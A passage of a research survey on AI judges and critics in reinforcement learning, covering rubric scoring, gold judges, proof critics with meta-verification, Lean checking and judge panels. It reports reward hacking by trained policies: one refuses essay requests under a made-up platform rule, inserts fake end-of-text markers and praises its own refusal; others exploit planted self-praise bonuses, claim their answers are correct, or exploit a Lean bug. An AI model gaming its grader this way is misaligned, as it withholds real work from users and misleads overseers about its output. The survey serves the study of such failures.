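Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also cancels a group's credit under certain conditions, such as advice that delays urgent care. It raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Most of the loss remained after regrouping, so the paper goes too far in saying that the medical criteria "are not to blame". The untrained model was still 17 points better on appropriateness, though it met fewer of the detailed criteria.

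These results also weaken the case for using HealthBench's standard score as an independent check. The score rose in Mahmoud and colleagues' run with the strong judge, but it also rose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the advice became less appropriate. A higher score may mean only that the policy has learned to cover more points.

Two judges from different companies then compared the policies' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model.

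| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse and writing better after rubric training. Their ratings for science were almost opposite, so a researcher who used only one judge as the gold standard could have reported either a great success or a clear failure, depending on which judge they chose.

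### What "gold" means when a model supplies it

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On medical questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400–600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

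Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their gold judge is not ground truth, and they rely on the change in direction rather than the size of the gap between the two scores. A judge that is always five points too strict lowers the whole curve but can't turn a rise into a fall, but one whose errors depend on the style of the answer could if the policy's style changes during training.

To make exploitation harder, they randomly left out 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a question, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. With half the criteria left out, the gold score late in training improved from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, so the policy was probably still exploiting the judge, though less than before.

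A gold score can also be too high because the policy has learned to fool the gold judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge by definition. The researchers had it score answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores.

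Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended up hacking the judge, reaching nearly the maximum reward while the gold score fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and started falling later. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent the hacking, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose slowly at first and then much faster after about 700–1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the answers of a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it had learned a strategy for getting high scores without doing the task. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, made up a platform rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response and then added a note praising its refusal. All 100 of the answers they inspected used this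 strategy. In its reasoning about the essay answer, gpt-oss-120b wrote that "there's no adversarial content" and gave it a 9.

The trick also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compared pairs of answers, the policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A policy trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, using fake end-of-text markers and made-up requirements that its own answer met. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't hold for every policy.

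Training on reasoning traces from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, may have made the reasoning judges better on ordinary answers, but it may also have made them more likely to share the gold judge's weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those traces, the policies still hacked them, but the gold score fell. Those policies apparently found tricks that worked only on the training judge.

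A gold score from a model is therefore better evidence of failure than of improvement. If it falls while the training reward rises, something has probably gone wrong, but if both rise, the policy may be giving better answers or fooling both judges. The verdicts on writing in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are ambiguous in the same way, although nothing in that paper suggests that its policy used tricks like these. Liu and colleagues found the deception by reading the answers, which took no expert knowledge because any reader can tell a refusal from an essay, but finding subtle medical errors would take a doctor.

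### How soon a policy finds a bias

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted judge biases one at a time to see how soon a policy would find each. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of tasks with detailed instructions. A judge scored each answer against a rubric, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had the chosen feature: certain words, good wishes to the user, praise of the answer itself or a particular format.

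They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the reward with the bonus exceeded the ordinary rubric score by a set margin and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The benchmark scores below come from HealthBench for the medical policies and from IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others.

| Training questions and feature | Odds ratio before hacking | Start of hacking (step) | Benchmark score after training |
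|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no bonus | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical, good wishes | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions, no bonus | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Policies found features with a higher ratio sooner, probably because training that encouraged good answers also encouraged the features that came with them. This resembles the result with planted trigger phrases in arithmetic, where a phrase was more likely to spread if it tended to accompany right answers. Six cases are too few to rule out other explanations,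 such as differences in how often the policy used each feature at the start.

Self-praise took the longest to emerge and did the most harm. A developer who tested either judge for 300 steps would have seen no sign of it. The policy never began to exploit the bonus for good wishes in instruction following or for the special format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare and that longer training might have changed the result.

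Once hacking began, most features spread quickly. The format spread more slowly, perhaps because the policy had trouble producing it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

A policy can also learn self-praise without a planted bonus for it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers containing claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric, which the judge could reward with high scores. The researchers regraded these answers with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, every answer received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the groups of eight, so the rubric could no longer separate better answers from worse ones in those groups.

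### One rule or the whole list

A constitution is similar to a rubric, but its rules apply to every answer. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that a judge's verdict on a rule can depend on how many other rules it considers. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without advising the parent to see a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice. When it checked the same reply against 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, including that one, it found no violation.

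Judges were almost always more lenient with the longer list, and every model tested became more inconsistent as the number of rules grew. Some of this leniency might be reasonable, because one rule can qualify another. In another case, an AI told a slightly drunk person to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. gpt-oss-120b found a violation when it considered only a rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, but with all 57 rules it reasoned that the reply encouraged safe behaviour. The melatonin verdict is harder to defend this way, because the judge mentioned a missing safety disclaimer and dismissed it as minor.

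This matters for feedback based on a constitution because developers may check the rules one at a time at one stage and all together at another. Constitutional AI applied one principle at a time. If a developer trains a policy by judging answers against single rules and later audits it against the whole constitution, the audit may pass answers that training would have penalized. If the developer uses the whole list for training, the policy may earn rewards for answers that break individual rules. Checking 57 rules separately avoids this but requires 57 judgements for each answer.

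Long lists may do less harm when the judge has to explain its verdict on each item. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges explained their verdicts on about 30 criteria at a time. On medical answers, judging each criterion separately instead changed their agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points. But agreement could stay the same even if the judges became more lenient, as long as the extra false positives replaced a similar number of false negatives.

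Vague rules cause problems even when a judge considers them one at a time. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* describes a test in which five models applied an adapted version of Claude's constitution to 5,000 scenarios from real conversations. For 20 of the 56 rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. A policy trained on one model's verdicts would therefore learn that model's interpretation of those rules, which may not be what the developers meant.

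Liao and colleagues made judges more consistent by clarifying the rules and training the judges further. Prompting the judges to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help. Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better verdicts, since a judge that never found a violation would be perfectly consistent. Developers still need to compare the verdicts with those of people who understand the rules.

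## Training a proof critic and checking it with a second critic

Most of the critics that policies learned to exploit were general-purpose models that stayed fixed during training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade proofs and a second critic to check the first one's objections, and they kept retraining the first critic as the policy improved. (This is a different Shao from the one who experimented with random rewards.) The resulting system wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language at the level of an olympiad gold medallist, which is strong evidence that a critic can be good enough to train a policy with.

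### How the critic learned to grade

Researchers at DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems that require a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote solutions, and mathematicians graded a sample of them.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details |
| 0 | a fatal error or a severe gap |

The critic sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists any faults it finds and then gives a grade. Its reward in training was at first

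R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the expert's grade, s′ is the critic's grade, and R_format is 1 if the critic follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't.

This reward does not depend on which faults the critic lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it divides by an expression that may be zero. A critic that overlooks the division, objects to a valid induction and gives the proof a 0 earns the full reward. That critic may be grading on general impression, and anyone who follows its advice will revise the induction and leave the real error in place.

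Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification. A meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. Experts graded a set of critiques to provide its training data. A critique gets 0 if all its objections are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them hold up and the wording and grade are also right. The critic's reward then became

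R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's grades for proofs stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier itself measured this improvement, and the critic had been training to satisfy it.

Meta-verification penalizes invented faults but not missed ones. Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must treat a critique that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only R_score penalizes a missed fault, and the penalty is mild for a proof that deserves a score of 0.5. The table gives the rewards for four critiques of such a proof, which has one real gap.

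| Critique | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap, grades 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the gap, invents another fault, grades 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds nothing, grades 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misses the gap, invents a fault, grades 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A critic that suspects a small gap but can't find it therefore earns more reward by accepting the proof than by guessing at a fault. This could make critics more lenient, which is already a common failing. The unchanged accuracy suggests the effect was small here, but the paper doesn't report false positives and false negatives separately.

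### Does checking the reasons improve the verdicts?

Kong and colleagues tested a similar reward and measured both kinds of error against expert labels. Their meta-verifier's task was easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each critique with an expert's notes on the proof. They trained a 35-billion-parameter critic and tested it on 94 proofs that were not in its training data, though that data may have included other proofs of the same problems. Each row of the table from the third on adds one change to the row above. The last column is calculated from the other two.

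| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 0.28 |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Rewarded for sound reasons too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| More expert-marked proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 0.37 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 0.58 |
| Eight readings, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 0.64 |
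| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 0.43 |

The critic rejected about five percentage points more of the invalid proofs when it was rewarded for sound reasons, but the difference could be chance because there were so few proofs. Balancing the training data had a much larger effect. The additional expert-marked proofs were mostly invalid, so the critic became too quick to reject proofs. To correct this, the researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples.

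*ProofVerifier* (2026) also reports an accurate critic, trained on a wide variety of proofs and rewarded only for its final verdict. Meta-verification may therefore not be essential if only the verdict is used. It matters more when a model uses the critique to revise its proof, as DeepSeek's model did.

### Rewarding the policy for an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek's policy had trouble judging its own work. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. The researchers therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the policy had to list its faults and grade it in the same way as the critic. Its reward was

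R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

Here, s is the critic's grade for the proof, R_score measures how close the policy's own grade is to s, and R_meta is the grade for the self-assessment. The table shows what different answers earn if the format is right.

| Critic's grade for the proof | Policy's self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | claims 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | names the gap, claims 0.5 | 0.62 |
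| 0.5 | claims 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | names the error, claims 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | claims 1 | 0.00 |

The policy still gets some reward for a failed attempt if it states that the attempt failed, but it gets the most reward by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

The reward for honesty depends on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the critic misses a fatal error and gives the proof a 1. If the policy also gives itself a 1, it earns the full reward, but if it reports the error and gives itself a 0, it earns only 0.76. Training therefore teaches the policy to predict the critic's grade, which is the same as being honest only when the critic is right.

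### Replacing human labels with repeated checks

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find, so Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. For each new proof, the critic wrote several independent critiques. If a critique reported a fault, the meta-verifier checked that critique several times and counted it as valid if most of the checks confirmed it. If enough of the critiques with the lowest grade were valid, the proof received that grade. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

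Repetition helps because a critic that usually misses a flaw may still notice it occasionally. If each reading notices it with probability c, the chance that n independent readings all miss it is

(1 − c)^n

All 64 readings miss the flaw about 0.1% of the time when c is 10%, but 53% of the time when c is 1%. If the critic cannot detect that kind of flaw, more readings don't help. When every reading misses the flaw, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next version of the critic learns to accept the same flaw.

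In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figures. The policy and critic may also share blind spots, because the policy began each round as a copy of the critic, and from the second round on the critic began as a model that combined the skills of both.

### Which results people graded

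| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | ahead of Google's gold-medal Deep Think model on the easier half, competitive on the harder half | experts |
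| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school league | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's critic |
| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | scores rose with repeated self-revision | DeepSeek's critic |

The last two rows are much weaker evidence. DeepSeek's policy was trained to satisfy this critic and its competitors were not, so the comparison favours DeepSeek even if the critic is fairly accurate.

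The contest results come from the policy and critic working together in a very large search. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. In another study, the model's proofs, apparently written without this search, earned 57.9% of the points on IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader.

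Across the three contests, the system fully solved 20 of 24 problems, and its proofs of those 20 passed all 64 checks. On the other four, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. The search results provide some evidence about the critic, but four unsolved problems are too few to estimate how often it accepts a bad proof. Shao and colleagues also don't report training a policy without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much that step contributed to the contest results.

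### Choosing a grader for a small model

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried an approach that needed much less compute. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO, using an existing open model as the critic. For each of about 5,000 training problems, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme that gave up to seven points for intermediate results and took points off for particular mistakes. The critic had to grade 1,024 proofs in every training step, so it had to be fast as well as accurate.

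They compared candidate critics on 438 solutions to 22 competition problems that people had already marked. For each solution, they calculated how far the critic's mark was from the critic's average for that problem, then compared this distance with the one from the human marks. If people give three solutions 7, 3 and 2 points, the distances are +3, −1 and −2. A critic that gives 5, 1 and 0 is two points too strict every time, but its distances are the same, so its error is zero. This measure suits GRPO, which also subtracts the group average.

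When the prompt required it to follow the marking scheme strictly, gpt-oss-20b had an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.36 to 1.57 for four other prompts. The researchers then tested different models and reasoning budgets on solutions to their own training problems, using Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the standard.

With medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b had an average error of 1.19 points. High effort lowered this only to 1.17, and switching to the larger gpt-oss-120b only to 1.16. Showing the critics a reference proof made all three slightly less accurate.

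The researchers chose gpt-oss-20b with medium effort because the alternatives were slower and hardly better. An average error of about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale is still large. The average also doesn't show whether the critic makes a few large errors that a policy could learn to trigger.

The next table shows how the small model improved. Gemini 3 Pro graded the proofs in IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench, a similar collection. IMO-AnswerBench contains problems whose final answers can be checked.

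| Model | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning on DeepSeek's proofs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on the critic's marks | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| Same model, combining many attempts | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Training on the critic's marks added almost nothing on IMO-ProofBench but more than 11 points on ProofBench. It also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, which is especially informative because a policy can't get a final answer right by writing a persuasive proof. Some of the gain may come from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, since the fine-tuned model often rambled until it reached its length limit and reinforcement learning made its answers shorter.

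The proof scores are less independent because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes for training, provided the standard for choosing the critic and graded the final tests. A team member with experience of grading such proofs read a sample to look for reward hacking. The evaluator found no clear evidence of it and agreed with Gemini on most problems, though Gemini was sometimes too generous. For example, Gemini gave 7 points to a solution to the second problem of IMO 2025 that the evaluator gave 0, because it used long calculations with algebraic errors and skipped major steps. For another calculation-heavy proof, the evaluator trusted the AI judge's verdict because the proof was so complex, so the human check was not fully independent where it would have been most useful.

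### What a proof in Lean settles

If a proof is formal, no critic has to judge its steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement, and fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Formal systems can also compete with informal ones in difficult contests. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes Lean proofs, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2.

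The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined 13 released versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their programs flagged 4,833 possible defects in about 10,000 statements. These figures don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms. In 398 cases, a program proved there was a defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

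Some statements left out a necessary assumption or half of the question. Lean's arithmetic conventions changed the meaning of others, even though the formulas could look right. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. Some statements had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, so their proofs were trivial.

Such defects can make a reward too easy or impossible to earn. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove can be harder to notice. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős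 had intended, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

The checking software can also have bugs. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one command could report success for a proof that the kernel had not properly checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, but policies find the same kind of exploitable error in AI critics.

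Many of the major AI proofs of 2026 came with Lean versions. A formal proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but the statement it proves is usually short, so people can examine it carefully when the proof is of a single famous theorem. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library.

Training is different because it uses thousands of problems, which language models often translate into Lean. Every translation must be checked, which again calls for an AI critic. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems chosen for their known defects, it caught 91% of the mismatches they asked it about, but only 24% of the mismatches it flagged were real.

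Training can still work when the translation into Lean is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translated a policy's most common answer into Lean and rewarded that answer only if Lean could prove it. Only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, but one policy trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the correct answers.

### What remains for critics of informal reasoning

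Critics that read ordinary language are still needed for proofs that nobody has translated into a formal language, and they have to check that a proof addresses the stated problem as well as that its steps are valid. *QED* (2026), which describes a separate system for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes quietly weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case. A critic that followed such a proof line by line could find no error, because the proof correctly established a different statement.

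Barkallah and colleagues split a proof into self-contained blocks, which gives it some of the structure of a formal proof without requiring Lean. But a language model does the splitting, so the blocks may not match the original argument. Having a model repair the translation reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Formal proofs can also help train critics of informal proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write proofs in which every sentence had a matching step in Lean. The models were not given Lean's output, so they couldn't use it to correct their mistakes. Lean then found the first step that failed, and another model classified the error as a mistake in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. This produced 10,634 labelled proofs without human marking.

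Lean's "correct" labels were more reliable than its "wrong" labels. When Claude Opus 5 reread a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed only 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled wrong. Often the mathematics was sound and only the Lean code had failed. The researchers removed the failure types most likely to have this cause, but Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps sound in each of the two largest remaining types. Opus 5 may have missed some real errors, so the labels could be more accurate than these figures suggest.

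The training helped despite these flawed labels. The table compares critics on IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by people. Balanced accuracy is the average of a critic's accuracy on fully correct proofs and its accuracy on all others, so guessing scores 50%.

| Critic | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human step labels (PRM800K) | 57.0% |
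| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean's labels | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.4% |

On ProcessBench, the Lean-trained critic scored 74.9%, while the one trained on human labels scored 83.0%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that a true but poorly justified step can be labeled differently in the two label sets. Lean rejects the step if the accompanying code doesn't prove it, while ProcessBench's annotators count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A critic trained on Lean's labels may therefore be too strict for a reader willing to fill in routine details.

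No kernel can supply the labels for a medical diagnosis or a legal argument. DeepSeek's approach could still apply in principle, since it needs only people who can grade the early answers and judge whether each objection is justified. Mathematicians can settle most disputes about a proof by working through the disputed step, but a doctor may need to know what happened to the patient before saying whether an objection was right. A meta-verifier given only the diagnosis and its critique wouldn't have that information.

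## Using several critics together

A second critic can catch an error that the first one missed, but only if the two don't miss the same errors. Suppose three critics each accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept a wrong answer 0.3³ of the time, or 2.7%. At least two of them accept it

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of the time, so a majority vote still lets through more than a fifth of the wrong answers. If the critics always make the same mistakes, consulting three of them is no better than consulting one.

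| Critics and rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Three independent critics, majority vote | 21.6% | 2.8% | 0.76 |
| Three independent critics, any one can reject | 2.7% | 27.1% | 0.70 |
| Three critics with identical mistakes, either rule | 30% | 10% | 0.60 |

Real critics make partly correlated errors. If 10 of every 100 wrong answers contain a flaw that none of the critics can detect, and their misses on the other 90 are independent, all three accept 11% of wrong answers, compared with 2.7% if all their errors were independent. Adding more critics that miss the same 10 flaws would not bring the figure below 10%.

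### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a panel of language models falls short of independence. The nine judges came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli converted the overlap in their mistakes into a number of "effective votes",

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main task φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined the panel, n could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

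The main task, MNLI, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two replies. The fourth column of the table gives the accuracy that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges with the same individual error rates.

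| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it would have been if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same MNLI verdict, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Using models from different developers hardly helped. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors more alike, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

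The comparison with the best single judge is slightly biased against the panel, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and a developer without labelled data wouldn't know which to pick. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was clearly better than a judge chosen at random.

Some of the shared mistakes on the three language tasks may not be mistakes. The correct label on those tasks was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Judges that share a reasonable minority reading are therefore counted as making the same error. But the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it had the fewest on RewardBench, where the labels don't depend on a poll.

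Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by Kohli's measure. They also took the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower but made different mistakes. This raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and a developer needs labelled examples to find such replacements.

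*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) objects that an average over all items can hide help that matters on only a few of them. One more vote can change a 5–4 verdict but not a 9–0 one. So another source of evidence may be worth having for close votes even if it hardly raises the number of effective votes.

Agreement is more informative when the models solve the problem themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models each worked out an answer, and the method chose the answer they agreed on. On four benchmarks this picked correct answers more often than four trained critics, including the 7- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRMs, though its lead over the larger PRM was narrow on at least one benchmark. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that go wrong separately seldom reach the same one, whereas critics that wrongly judge a solution with a yes or no all give the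 same verdict. The method compares final answers, so it can't grade a proof.

### Combining lists of faults

A critic reading a long solution can report specific faults, which other critics can then check. Wang and colleagues at Amazon used this approach in Reasoning Jury, a system in which several models look for faults separately and then combine their findings.

The system numbers the steps of the trace and gives every juror the problem, the trace and the final answer. Each juror returns a list of faults. For each fault, it must name the steps involved, explain what is wrong, quote the passage and rate the severity as neutral, minor, major or fatal. Jurors must drop any criticism vague enough to apply to a different problem. They don't see each other's lists at this stage, so an early opinion can't sway the rest.

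The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In merging, one model rereads the trace alongside all the lists, checks each reported fault, removes duplicates and adds anything the jurors missed. In discussion, a moderator calls on each juror in turn to defend, concede or extend its claims, until a full round produces no new arguments. A fault stays in the final verdict if a majority endorsed it or nobody contested it.

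Wang and colleagues gave the moderator the discussion but not the problem or the trace, so that it wouldn't judge the mathematics itself and then favour the jurors who agreed with it. They didn't test whether hiding the trace makes a difference.

The table compares three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which gave the most striking result, with two stronger models on the olympiad solutions of Hard2Verify. The share of correct steps flagged as wrong is calculated from the published figures.

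| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy alone | 52–55% | 6–7% | 67–69% |
| Three copies, majority vote | 52% | 6% | 67.4% |
| Three copies, every reported fault counts | 74% | 13% | 80.2% |
| Three copies, discussion | 79% | 14% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 63% | 10% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 83% | 15% | 83.9% |

With discussion, the three copies scored about 9 points more than Opus 4.6 and 13 more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6. Discussion used almost eight times as many tokens as Opus 4.6, but each token cost much less. Merging cost $6.50 and scored 80.3%.

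No jury clearly beat GPT-5.4, which was far ahead of the other single models. A jury of five that included GPT-5.4 scored 84.4%, half a point more than GPT-5.4 alone, but that difference is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. The other four together scored 81.7%, eight points above the best of them alone. The three gpt-oss copies came close to GPT-5.4, as they had on DeltaBench.

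Wang and colleagues compared costs only with Opus 4.6, so the saving relative to the one equally accurate model is unknown. They also prefer open models because the terms of use of most frontier models restrict training other models on their output.

### Why combining worked when voting didn't

The two papers seem to disagree about panels, but both found that majority votes add little. Voting added almost nothing in Kohli's experiments and nothing for the three gpt-oss copies. Pandit and colleagues' majority vote over 16 low-effort readings was similarly unhelpful. When critics miss nearly half of the wrong steps, a majority vote would barely help even if their errors were independent. If three independent critics each miss 46% of wrong steps, at least two of them will miss the same step 44% of the time.

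Counting every reported fault works better here because the critics miss many faults but seldom object to a correct step. Combining their lists therefore adds many real faults and relatively few false ones. For critics that often raise false alarms, the same rule could make the results worse overall.

The copies' mistakes overlapped. All three missed the same 26% of the wrong steps, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their mistakes had been independent. That is still far below the 45–48% each missed alone, which suggests that much of what a critic overlooks in a long proof varies by chance from one reading to the next. Juries of five different open models scored 80–81%, no better than the three copies, so the gain did not require different models.

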